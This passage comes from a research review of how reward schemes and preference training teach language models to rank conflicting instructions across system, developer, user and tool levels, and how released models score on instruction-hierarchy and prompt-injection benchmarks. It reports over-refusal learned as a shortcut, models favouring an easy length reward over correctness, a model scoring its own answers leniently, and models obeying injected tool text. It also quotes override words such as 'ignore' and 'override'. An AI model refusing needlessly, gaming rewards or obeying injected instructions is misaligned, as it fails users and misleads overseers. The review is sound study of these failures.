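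When a response had to meet every criterion to pass, only 21 of the 6,000 responses earned any reward, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups contained only zeros. One response that earned 92% of the available points received zero, the same as a useless response. Under the researchers' two graded schemes, 62.2% of responses earned some reward. The researchers only rescored existing responses under the pass-or-fail scheme and did not train a model on it, so the study shows how little pass-or-fail rewards distinguish between responses, but not how badly a model would learn from them.

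The simpler of their graded schemes uses s, the share of positive points that a response earns, and v, the share of negative points that it incurs:

reward = max(0, 15s − 4.5v) + 5 if the response is perfect

The other scheme raises the score to a power and adds a bonus for questions with longer lists of criteria. The model's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 36.2% to 49.8% with the first scheme and 50.2% with the second. Partial credit alone cannot explain the gain, because an existing scheme that also judged each criterion separately, but gave it a fixed weight by category, reached only 39.6%. The researchers credit the bonus for longer lists with strengthening the signal on difficult questions. But that bonus multiplies the rewards of all six responses in a group by the same number, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it out, so something else must explain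 the difference.

Adding up points is a problem if the goal is a ranking, because it teaches a weighted compromise. Under the formula above, a response that meets every positive criterion but also commits every listed fault earns 10.5 points, the same as a faultless response that meets 70% of the positive criteria.

### Scoring each requirement separately

Even when a grader checks each requirement separately, GRPO can lose the difference between passing one check and passing two. The NVIDIA paper *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two pass-or-fail checks and two responses. If the first response passes neither check and the second passes one, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second response passes both checks, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference.

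GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each check, then adds the advantages. Passing one check then gives +0.71, and passing both gives +1.41. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, adopts GDPO because adding the rewards first can let the one that varies most dominate the update, whatever weights the developer chose. The reward for a principle that one response in eight follows varies less than the reward for one that half the responses follow, so separate scoring should help a neglected principle. It cannot help if no response follows the principle, because every response then gets the same score on that check.

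In tests on calling external tools, Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with both methods. GDPO made modest gains, raising the share of correctly formatted responses from 76.3% to 80.7% and accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%, averaged over five runs. But neither method determines which requirement should take priority when two conflict. If every response follows exactly one of A and C, the two advantages are equal and opposite, so they cancel out unless the developer gives A more weight.

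Weights are an unreliable way to express priority. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded DeepSeek-R1-7B for solving mathematics problems correctly and for keeping its responses under 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to meet. When the two rewards had equal weights, the model almost always met the limit within about 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell at first. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model broke the limit, but reducing it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

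What worked better was a condition: the model earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct. These are the results on AIME, a competition for school students:

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, two independent rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, two independent rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
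| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With independent rewards, both methods produced a model that kept its answers short at the expense of getting them right. This is the closest these experiments come to a single overriding rule, and the model favored the easiest requirement over the most important one. When short answers were rewarded only if they were correct, the model's accuracy with GDPO rose above its starting level.

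This kind of condition works almost like a ranking, because the lower requirement counts only once the model has met the higher one. In the bank's app, however, the top principle, A, is probably also the easiest to meet, since a refusal always satisfies it. If the rewards for B and C were conditional on A, the model couldn't earn them by sacrificing A, but it could still earn the reward for A by refusing. The grader would therefore also have to treat a needless refusal as a failure.

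### Remedies that keep the checks objective

Developers have good reasons to use pass-or-fail checks despite these problems. A script that searches for a forbidden number or compares an answer with a known solution gives the same verdict every time, and persuasive wording does not affect it. A model acting as judge makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to reinforce the responses that exploit them. This is one argument for scripted graders like those in OpenAI's IH-Challenge. Scripts also run quickly. In the medical study, the judge needed a separate call for every criterion of every response, and these calls took up most of a 26-hour training run.

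Scripts have gaps too, but a developer can find and fix them more easily than flaws in a judge model, so remedies that keep using the script to decide the reward are preferable where they work.

The simplest remedy is to sample more responses. At a pass rate of 1%, a group needs 69 responses for an even chance of containing at least one success. Sampling that many for every prompt takes a lot of compute, but it is practical for the few prompts where a principle is failing. *Dynamic sampling*, a common alternative, discards uniform groups and replaces them with mixed ones. This makes training more efficient overall, but as Qu and colleagues point out, it throws out the hardest prompts. In the bank example, C would still account for less than 3% of the remaining groups.

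Qu and colleagues' remedy, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), helps the model succeed. They added the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem and told the model to build on it. The grader still checked only the final answer. The model trained on problems with and without this help, and what it learned with the help carried over to problems without it. In eight attempts per problem, it found at least one correct answer on about 13% more of the hard problems than models trained on mixtures of easy and hard problems did. Several other ways of encouraging the model to explore, such as rewarding it for more varied output, did not work.

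For a losing principle, the help could be one sentence in the prompt reminding the model that the user's preference applies. The model can already repeat a question, so the reminder might raise its success rate from 1% to nearly 100% at once. It is less certain that the habit would persist without the reminder. Qu and colleagues think that what a model learns with help carries over to prompts without it partly because the model revisits and revises its reasoning, but a short reply to a bank customer may involve very little reasoning.

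Scripts can also give partial credit. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) split hard mathematics problems into chains of smaller questions, each with an answer that a script could check. If the model failed more than half of its eight attempts at a problem, it tried again with the smaller questions in the prompt. Half of the reward depended on how many smaller questions it answered correctly before its first mistake, and the other half on getting everything right, including the original problem. Average accuracy on four tests was 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for ordinary pass-or-fail training.

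In a second stage, they added a judge model that scored only the responses the script had already passed, based on how much of the reasoning was useful. Wrong answers earned nothing. Accuracy rose slightly, to 66.4%, and responses became about 16% shorter. A developer could use the same arrangement for principles that no script can check, such as being tactful, by letting the judge score only replies that satisfy every higher-priority principle that a script can check.

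The rule that credit stops at the first mistake is also useful for rankings, although the researchers used it only for mathematics. Suppose that a prompt contains three compatible instructions and that a script checks them from the top down, giving a third of the reward for each one that the response follows before the first failure:

| Instructions that the response follows | Reward |
|---|---|
| Second and third, but not the first | 0 |
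| First and third, but not the second | 1/3 |
| First and second, but not the third | 2/3 |
| All three | 1 |

As a strict ranking requires, the model cannot make up for breaking a higher instruction by following any number of lower ones. But it still earns reward for each instruction it follows, provided it also follows all those above it. If a higher instruction rules out a lower one, the script has to leave the lower one out of the score, or the model could never earn full credit. The developer therefore has to work out which instructions remain in force for each training prompt. This is straightforward when a program generates the prompts from templates, but much harder for real conversations.

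## What happens when language models are trained on conflicting instructions?

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) were the first researchers to train a language model on an explicit ranking of instructions, and they worried that it would learn too simple a rule. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on three levels: system messages from the developer, user messages, and the output of tools such as web searches.

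The training data contained two kinds of examples. In the first, the lower-level instructions were compatible with the higher-level ones. A request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" was split into pieces and spread across the levels, and the model had to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, the lower-level instructions conflicted with the higher-level ones, and the model had to respond as if it had never seen the lower-level ones, or refuse if there was no other way to proceed.

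Wallace and colleagues defined conflict more broadly than a full ranking does. If a user asks a car salesman bot to explain the equations of fluid flow, the request contradicts nothing in the system message, but they still wanted the model to refuse. They also wanted the model to ignore every instruction on a web page. In their data, tool-level instructions therefore lost every conflict and never appeared without one. This was intentional, although they listed a more refined policy as future work.

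Training made the model more robust on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved robustness by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. Explaining the ranking in the system message instead of training the model on it worked much less well.

Wallace and colleagues identified a risk that the model could learn never to follow lower-priority instructions, the rule "obey A and ignore the rest". On most tests with harmless instructions, the trained model did almost as well as a comparison model trained without the ranking. It did worse on harmless questions about the system message, such as whether the model has a browser, and on harmless requests surrounded by text that looks like an attempt to bypass safety training. The researchers had designed both of these tests to target likely weak points, and they expected no noticeable harm in ordinary use.

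Some of the over-refusal may have come from the target responses. In one training example, the system message sets up a bot that suggests hobbies, and the user tells it to recommend underwater ironing to everyone and push expensive equipment. The target response is "Sorry, I can't help with that." A full ranking would not require a refusal, since the bot could ignore the instruction and offer to suggest a hobby. One test also counted refusals of unreasonable user instructions as successes, so a model that refused at any sign of conflict would have passed it.

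### Refusal as a learned shortcut

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, examined what triggers such refusals. They tested versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, two families of open language models, that had gone through StruQ or SecAlign. These are training methods that teach a model to resist prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions placed in the text it processes. The researchers put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in each prompt and recorded how often the model refused each one. These are the results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

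| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, original | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Attacks in this kind of training data often come late in the prompt, so a model can fit the data by rejecting whatever comes later. Words that are common in attacks also triggered refusals. Adding just one, such as "override", to a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50%, while adding an ordinary technical term of similar length did not.

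StruQ and SecAlign train a model to separate attacks from harmless text, not to rank several levels of priority, so these results do not show what a model learns from a ranking. But training data with ranked instructions contains the same cues, since lower-priority messages usually come later and often contain words like "ignore".

*Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three problems with using reinforcement learning to train models on conflicting instructions. A model may fail because the instructions are too complicated, even if it understands their priority. A model acting as judge may give the wrong score. The model in training may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing even harmless requests. OpenAI built its IH-Challenge training set partly to prevent such shortcuts.

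Guo and colleagues addressed the first problem by keeping the instructions simple. They addressed the second by writing a script for each task that checks whether the response obeys the higher-priority message. In their example of an error this avoids, a system message told a model to label text as "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and a developer message told it to capitalise the label. The model correctly answered "positive" in lower case, but a judge model ruled that the attack had succeeded.

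During training, a second model writes the lower-priority messages and adapts them to the first model's current weaknesses. This should also reduce the number of uniform groups, although Guo and colleagues do not make this argument. The responses in a group are unlikely to all fail because the instructions are simple, and unlikely to all pass because the conflicts get harder as the model improves.

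To discourage shortcuts, they used four families of tasks:

| Family | Example | Can a bare refusal pass? |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | Never reveal the PIN, or always include the word "kiwi" | Yes, if the rule only forbids something |
| Two to six rules at once | Include "kiwi", write valid JSON (a data format) and never reveal the PIN | Rarely |
| Rules that depend on the input | Find the last city named in a message and report it in a fixed format | No |
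| Harmless requests that look forbidden | Give a made-up PIN for testing, when the system message protects the real one | No |

The researchers also trained versions without some of the families. All the scores below are averages over several tests, and higher is better, including for over-refusal:

| Training tasks | Robustness to conflicts | Over-refusal score | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
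| All four families | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without the harmless requests | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Only multiple rules and rules that depend on the input | 92.4% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 75.1% |

Removing the harmless requests made the model refuse much more often, yet its robustness and safety scores went up. A developer who looked only at those two scores would have chosen the less useful model.

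The last row is more surprising. This version had no harmless requests in its conflict training either, but it was almost as helpful as the version trained on all four families. One likely reason is that it also lacked the single-rule tasks, which include many prohibitions that a bare refusal satisfies. A bare refusal fails when the response must also be valid JSON and contain the word "kiwi". Combining a prohibition with a positive requirement may therefore prevent much of the over-refusal, although Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

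### Which conflicts improved

Training on all four families raised the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. People paid to attack the model succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before training. Training also reduced over-refusal on harmless requests like those in the training set, where the share handled correctly rose from 79% to 100%. It did not reduce over-refusal on harmless requests adapted from TensorTrust, a separate collection of attacks and defences, where the share went from 91% to 90%. Including harmless requests in training still helped outside the training set, since the version trained without them was much less helpful on the separate safety tests.

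The model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 46% to 40%. OpenAI lists these results under the heading "No capability regressions", which better describes the science and mathematics scores in the same table. Ordinary requests may have influenced the model less than before, but a change in its writing style could also have lowered these scores.

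The results for individual pairs of roles bear more directly on whether the model learned a ranking:

| Conflict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |

The results fit the rule "do not let the user override anyone" better than they fit "obey the system message and ignore the rest" or a full ranking. This rule settles the two conflicts that improved, system against user and developer against user, and does not apply to system against developer. If the model had learned to obey only the system message, both conflicts involving the system message should have improved, and developer against user should not have. A full ranking should have improved all three, since 86% leaves room for improvement.

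Guo and colleagues do not explain why the model failed to improve on conflicts between system and developer messages, but lopsided training data could be the cause. In all four full example tasks that they print, the lower-priority message comes from the user. If most of the training set was similar, the model had little evidence about how to rank system against developer messages, which is one of the comparisons between neighbouring levels that it needs. Its performance on these conflicts did not get worse either, so the model added a narrow skill to an ability it already had.

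The scripts also don't train the model to follow the parts of a user's message that are compatible with the higher-priority instruction, which a full ranking would require. They check only the higher-priority instruction, so in a conflict, a response that obeys it and ignores everything else the user asked for earns the same reward as one that drops only the conflicting part. The harmless requests correct for refusals, but the conflict tasks would not penalize a model that answers and leaves out compatible details.

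### Training on all ten pairs of a five-level ranking

Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, carried out a more complete test. They numbered five levels from the top down:

- **0:** the platform's rules
- **1:** the developer's system prompt
- **2:** settings for the individual user, such as language or format
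- **3:** the user's message
- **4:** data returned by tools

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 examples, most of them without conflicts. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) on about 8,700 preference pairs covering all ten types of conflict between two levels. They planned between 500 and 1,500 examples of each type, so none was missing or very rare. Only 29% of the planned two-level conflicts involved the platform's rules, compared with 40% if every type had the same number of examples. They also added about 1,000 examples with conflicts among three or more levels.

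Another 2,000 pairs protected against over-refusal. Each has a harmless request containing words common in attacks, such as "Forget about the history and just explain what Python is." The preferred response answers the question and the rejected one refuses.

#### Larger margins for more serious violations

Standard DPO treats every conflict as equally important. Bolliger and Jäger subtracted a margin δ inside the loss, which makes the model separate the two responses further when the violation is more serious:

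loss = −log σ(β · Δ − δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, and Δ is how far the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses has widened since the reference version of the model. They set β to 0.1. If i is the winner's level and j the loser's, the two versions of the margin are

linear: δ = 0.3 · (j − i)

bilateral: δ = 0.3 · (j − i) · (4 − i)

The linear margin depends only on the distance between the levels. The bilateral margin also grows with the rank of the winner. Setting δ to 0 gives standard DPO. The size of each update is proportional to σ(δ − β · Δ), so at the start, when Δ is 0, the factors are:

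| Conflict | Standard DPO | Linear | Bilateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform against tool data | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Platform against developer | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Developer against user settings | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| User against tool data | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The difference grows as training continues. With the bilateral margin, the factor for platform against tool data falls to 0.5 only when Δ reaches 48, compared with 3 for user against tool data. The margin keeps the model learning from the most serious conflicts for longer, but it also directs more of the training towards the top level, possibly at the expense of the order below it.

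#### Results by distance between levels

A judge model counted a response as correct if it followed the higher instruction and did not also follow the lower one. The test contained 458 conflicts, and the overall score gives each of the ten pairs equal weight:

| Training | All pairs | One level apart | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 20.0% | 22.7% | 31.1% | 35.0% |
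| Standard DPO | 81.4% | 70.4% | 88.2% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Linear margin | 71.9% | 61.9% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Bilateral margin | 83.8% | 71.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 97.5% |

The first row overstates the improvement, because the untrained model had never seen the special tokens that marked the levels and returned an empty response to about half of the conflicts. When Bolliger and Jäger presented a sample of the conflicts as plain text, the untrained model scored 66.0% and the model trained with standard DPO scored 79.0%.

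Even so, the 81.4% from standard DPO is strong evidence that training on conflicts does not always reduce a ranking to one overriding rule. A model that always obeyed the top level, the platform's rules, and otherwise guessed would score 70%. The model trained with standard DPO scored 88.5% on the four pairs that include the platform's rules. It also learned much of the order below them, scoring 76.7% on the other six pairs, where guessing would give at most 50%.

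This experiment lacked two of the three proposed causes of collapse. The data covered all ten pairs fairly evenly, and each preference pair showed the model a right and a wrong response instead of giving it a pass-or-fail reward. A developer whose training conflicts nearly all involve the top level could still get a different result.

The higher scores for levels further apart resemble those of the small transformers that inferred an order from neighbouring pairs, but the training schedule offers a simpler explanation. Bolliger and Jäger trained the model in three passes. The first used conflicts between levels at least three apart, the second added levels two apart, and the third added neighbours. The model was therefore trained on the most distant conflicts in all three passes, but on conflicts between neighbours in only one.

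The effect of the margins is uncertain. For every pair, the linear margin is larger than zero and no larger than the bilateral one. If larger margins steadily improved the model, the linear version should have scored between the other two, but it scored lowest. Bolliger and Jäger suggest that the linear margin acts as a restraint, lowering accuracy on conflicts somewhat but also reducing refusals. But they trained each version only once, so the difference could also be due to chance. The choice of test prompts alone gives the averages a standard error of just under 2 points, so the bilateral version's 2.4-point lead over standard DPO is weak evidence that its margin helps.

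It is also unclear which rule the models learned. The levels always appear in the prompt in order of rank, so "the earlier instruction wins" fits all ten pairs. It also fits the conflicts between task instructions that Chen and colleagues used. This simple rule reproduces the entire ranking, so a model that prefers simple rules would not necessarily learn "obey the top level". Neither the main test nor the plain-text version changes the order of the levels.

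### Refusing when levels are hard to tell apart

The model had two ways to tell which level text belonged to. Special tokens marked where each level began and ended, and the model's representation of every token included a segment embedding, a learned set of numbers for the token's level. Bolliger and Jäger trained one version with the linear margin but without the segment embeddings. Removing the embeddings lowered the score on conflicts only from 71.9% to 67.7%, but raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 2.4% to 57.6%.

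The average also hides a large change in which conflicts the model handled well:

| Conflict | With segment embeddings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Four pairs with the platform's rules (average) | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| Developer against tool data | 69.2% | 59.6% |
| User settings against tool data | 75.7% | 40.5% |
| User against tool data | 66.0% | 22.6% |

A model should usually refuse politely when an instruction breaks the platform's rules, and usually carry on with its task when tool data contains an instruction it should ignore. A model that refuses by default would do well on the first kind of conflict and badly on the second, which is close to what happened. Refusing by default was the closest that any of these experiments came to a single overriding rule.

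The special tokens still identified each level, so the model had the information it needed but did not use it reliably. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the level was less available. Segment embeddings make it more available by marking every token. Zheng and colleagues also encouraged a model to use that information by training it to reason about priority before answering.

The refusals extended to ordinary conversations without marked levels, where the version trained without segment embeddings scored 6.5 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the original Llama model. But it resisted 96.9% of the attacks in TensorTrust, more than any other version. Every prompt in that test is an attack, so a model that refuses everything gets a nearly perfect score.

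The other versions also refused too much on XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The table includes a version trained on a ranking with only three levels:

| Training | Refused harmless versions of the conflict prompts | Refused harmless XSTest questions, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 12.0% | 58.8% |
| Linear margin | 2.4% | 46.5% |
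| Bilateral margin | 5.7% | 44.4% |
| Linear margin, no segment embeddings | 57.6% | 73.5% |
| Linear margin, three levels | 7.4% | 16.9% |

Before training, the model refused 19.4% of the XSTest questions. The 2,000 harmless training pairs may have kept refusals low on prompts that resembled the training data, but refusals still rose sharply on a different kind of question. Guo and colleagues' model also improved on harmless requests like those in its training set, but not on the ones adapted from TensorTrust. Developers who train with matched harmless examples therefore need to test the model on requests from a different source.

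Counting refusals also misses models that answer the user but ignore a low-ranking preference. In the bank's app, a model that answered every question but never repeated it would refuse nothing, yet it would be ignoring C. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Bolliger and Jäger report a separate score for whether a trained model still follows such a preference when nothing opposes it. The closest evidence comes from ordinary two-part conversations, where the user's request is the only instruction. The bilateral version scored 7.4 overall, the same as the original model. It did better on the first request (8.3 against 7.9) and slightly worse on the follow-up (6.6 against 6.8), which often asked it to revise its first answer.

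### Merging the top three levels

Bolliger and Jäger also tested whether a shorter, three-level ranking is enough. They merged the platform's rules, the developer's prompt and the user settings into one system level, and kept the user's message and tool data as separate levels. They removed the conflicts among the merged levels, about 17% of the training set, and trained with the linear margin. This version scored 77.8% overall, compared with 71.9% for the five-level version with the same margin, even though the test still included all ten pairs.

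The scores on the three merged pairs differed widely:

| Merged pair | Three levels, linear margin | Five levels, linear margin | Five levels, standard DPO | Five levels, bilateral margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform against developer | 75.0% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 72.2% |
| Platform against user settings | 81.8% | 84.8% | 90.9% | 87.9% |
| Developer against user settings | 51.1% | 48.9% | 62.2% | 77.8% |

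The three-level version was not trained on any of these pairs and had no markers to separate them. It probably did well on the first two because the original model already recognised safety rules by their content, as Bolliger and Jäger suggest. When the conflict is over whether to answer in French or German, the content doesn't indicate which instruction came from the developer.

Bolliger and Jäger describe the 51.1% score on conflicts between developer and user settings as a collapse. A low score is what the overriding-rule claim predicts for a pair below the top level, but merging the levels cannot explain it by itself. The five-level version with the same margin was trained on that pair and scored 48.9%. The test contained 45 such conflicts, so the difference is one response, 23 correct against 22. The pair was also hard to learn with the linear margin, and the other two training methods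 did better on it.

The merged block still placed the developer's prompt before the user settings. If the three-level version had learned "the earlier instruction wins" as a general rule, it should have done well on this pair, so it had probably learned something more specific about the marked levels. The five-level versions could still have learned the positional rule.

Merging also raised the score on conflicts between user and tool data, from 66.0% for the matching five-level version to 88.7% for the three-level version, perhaps because the model had fewer distinctions to learn. The three-level version refused far fewer XSTest questions, possibly because many of the removed conflicts had a refusal as the preferred response. But in a separate test that hid an unrelated question in the user's text, it answered the hidden question in 47.2% of its substantive responses, compared with 13.9%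 for the five-level version. Bolliger and Jäger did not train a three-level version with standard DPO or the bilateral margin, the two methods that did best with five levels.

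## Do released models follow one rule, a ranking or a mixture?

Bolliger and Jäger knew their models' training data but could not tell whether the models had learned a ranking or the rule "the earlier instruction wins". The training data for commercial models are private, so outsiders can infer the rule only from behaviour.

Low accuracy is weak evidence for an overriding rule. With five levels, a model that obeys the top level and otherwise guesses would average 70% across all the pairs, and so would a model that had learned the full ranking but slipped 30% of the time on every pair. What separates them is the pattern of errors:

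| What the model follows | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Overriding rule | Almost no errors when the dominant principle is involved, guesswork in other conflicts |
| Full ranking | Few errors, and the same winner when the wording, position or subject changes |
| Weighted balance | Most errors between principles of similar weight, and several lower principles can together beat a higher one |
| Switching by context | The winner changes with something that should not matter, such as the subject or the type of task |

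A good test also swaps which instruction has priority. For example, the system message could ask for English and the user for French, and then the other way round. A model that ranks the system message above the user answers in English the first time and in French the second. A model that always prefers English is right only the first time, so it scores 50%, the same as a model that guesses.

Researchers also have to rule out the possibility that a model can't follow complex instructions even when they don't conflict. *IFHierBench* (2026) tests instructions nested inside other instructions, with no conflicts between them. At three levels of nesting, GPT-5.5 satisfied every instruction in 35.3% of prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 22.7%, and every other model did so in 6% or less. These models would do badly on a long list of ranked instructions even if they had learned the ranking perfectly.

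Even a clear pattern in a model's behavior can be an artifact of how it was measured. *IatroBench* (2026) compares a model's answers when a layperson and a physician ask the same medical question, to find models that can give the answer but withhold it from laypeople. A Claude Opus model seemed to do this when it graded its own answers, with a gap of 0.65 points in the score for harmful omissions, but the gap was only 0.06 when an independent judge did the grading.

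### Twelve levels in random order

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the test with the most levels. In each of its 853 tasks, the prompt marks instructions with priority numbers and includes a rule that the model should follow the lower number in a conflict. Half of the tasks are short programming problems with 12 style instructions, each at its own level. The rest use the prompts of 46 real AI agents, with up to seven levels.

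In one programming task, the instruction with priority 1 is to include the MIT licence notice, the one with priority 2 is to include the Apache notice, and the one with priority 10 is to include no notice. Other instructions conflict over quotation marks, type hints (labels that state what kind of data a function takes) and the length of variable names. The researchers assigned the priorities at random and shuffled them, so always following the earlier instruction or always preferring one kind of instruction would not work.

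A response passes only if it follows every winning instruction and, in the programming tasks, the code also works. These are some of the scores, all with high reasoning effort:

| Model | Results published | All tasks | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 42.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 39.4% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 33.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Later revision | – | 53.9% |
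| GPT-5.6-sol | Later revision | – | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Later revision | – | 50.4% |

The newer models did no better than the older ones on the programming tasks. None of the models tested is among the strongest available in December 2026, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels, such as attempts to extract the system message. GPT-5.4's 39.4% is lower partly because a task counts as passed only if the model follows every winning instruction. In the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 followed all six winning style instructions 67.9% of the time. If its errors were independent, it followed each one about 94% of the time. The other tasks have about 13 winning instructions each, and the published figures imply that GPT-5.4 passed about 18% of these tasks. On the same assumption, it followed each instruction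 roughly 87% of the time.

The scoring does not explain the whole gap, though. A model that followed each instruction 99% of the time would pass about 94% of the programming tasks and 88% of the others. Grading errors may account for some of the failures. A human reviewer checked 100 of the tests that a language model had written for the agent tasks and found 81 faithful to the instruction, 11 unclear and 8 wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score of about 80% is attainable, but one task can depend on several tests, so the highest attainable score for the agent tasks may be lower.

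#### What the scores rule out

The programming scores are too high for a model that obeys only the top instruction. In the licence example, such a model would include the MIT notice and follow its own habits on quotation marks, type hints and variable names. Because the priorities are random, each habit would match the higher-priority instruction about half the time, so the model would get all three right about one time in eight. GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the programming tasks, which it could hardly have done without also following the priority order among the lower instructions.

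This is good evidence that a released model can apply a ranking spelled out in its prompt, but it does not show that training has given the model a ranking of its own. Geerts and colleagues' small transformers behaved differently depending on whether they read an order from the input or stored it in their parameters, and the overriding-rule claim is about orders stored in the parameters.

Reasoning made a large difference. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed only 15.5% of the programming tasks. Without a separate reasoning stage, the Claude models worked through each conflict in the visible answer. They stopped doing this when given a little reasoning, and so did worse than with none. These models seem to work out the ranking step by step, and to do much worse when they can't.

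The 15.5% is also close to the 12.5% expected from a model that obeys only the top instruction. But a model that tried to follow the whole ranking and got each of six instructions right 73% of the time would also score about 15%. A breakdown of errors by priority level would distinguish the two.

#### More levels and different numbers

Zhang and colleagues tested how the number of levels affects accuracy, using three versions of the programming tasks, each with six winning instructions. The first had six levels and no conflicts, the second had eight levels and an average of 3.5 conflicting pairs, and the third had 12 levels and an average of 9.8. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons between one version and the next. From the first version to the third, the drop ranged from 6.8 points for a small Qwen model to 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

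Sonnet 4.6 scored 39.1% on the 12-level tasks, so it must have scored about 63% on the version without conflicts. It therefore failed more than a third of the tasks even when no instructions conflicted. The versions with more levels also have more conflicts and longer prompts, so the experiment does not show whether the levels, the conflicts or the prompt length caused the decline.

Changing how the prompt expresses priority also affected the results. When the researchers replaced ranks, where 1 is highest, with scores, where the largest number wins, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points on the programming tasks and Opus 4.6 lost 8.0, while one Qwen model gained 5.9. They then changed each score by up to 3 without changing the order, and for five of the six models, between 8% and 17% of individual outcomes flipped.

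In a full ranking only the order matters, so these flips suggest that the models apply the ranking imperfectly. They would point to a weighted balance only if larger gaps between the numbers made the higher instruction more likely to win. Running the unchanged prompts twice would show how many of the flips are ordinary variation between runs.

### Two levels and many kinds of requirement

Another approach keeps the levels fixed and varies what the instructions are about. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, either between the system message and the user or between the user and text returned by a tool. Overall scores in mid-2026 ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The average was 84.6% when the user contradicted the system message and 69.6% when tool text contradicted the user.

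If rank alone decided the winner, a model should resist tool text about equally well whatever the text asks for. These are the percentages of conflicts in which models did resist it:

| Model | Answer format | Accurate content | Disclosure | Choice of tool actions | Tool settings | User's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 88 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
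| GLM 5 | 38 | 57 | 91 | 92 | 88 | 65 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Average of all 32 | 50 | 67 | 80 | 78 | 77 | 67 |

Opus 4.6 behaved exactly as a model that ranks user instructions above tool instructions should. A model following the simpler rule "ignore every instruction in tool text" would behave the same way, and OpenAI's Model Spec gives such text no authority anyway, so this test cannot distinguish the ranking from the simpler rule.

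GLM 5 usually refused to leak information or take unauthorised actions, but it often followed instructions in web pages or emails to add an emoji or change language. That looks more like a rule against harmful actions than one about who has authority. McCauley and colleagues tried to use requests that are harmless in isolation, but acknowledge that some may overlap with behaviour developers already target in safety training.

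Qwen 3 235B has the most uniform errors of the four. It followed the tool text in more than 90% of cases for every kind of conflict involving it, and a detailed warning about such text in the system message did not help. This is close to a single rule, "do what the tool text says", which is the reverse of the rule developers intend. The rule doesn't cover conflicts between the system message and the user, where the model followed the system message 60.4% of the time.

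Even in conflicts between the system message and the user, how often models obeyed an instruction depended on its subject. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool in 89.5% of conflicts but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. Both bans come from the same level, so a ranking cannot explain the difference. A weighted balance could explain it if models have a strong habit of using tools and a total ban opposes that habit more directly.

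Context changed the outcome too. Grok 4.20 resisted instructions in tool text 31.0% of the time with no warning about them and 88.9% with a detailed one. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%. Across all the models, resistance fell from 75.4% to 64.0% when the injected instruction came with a request to pause the original task and formatting that made it seem separate from the tool's data.

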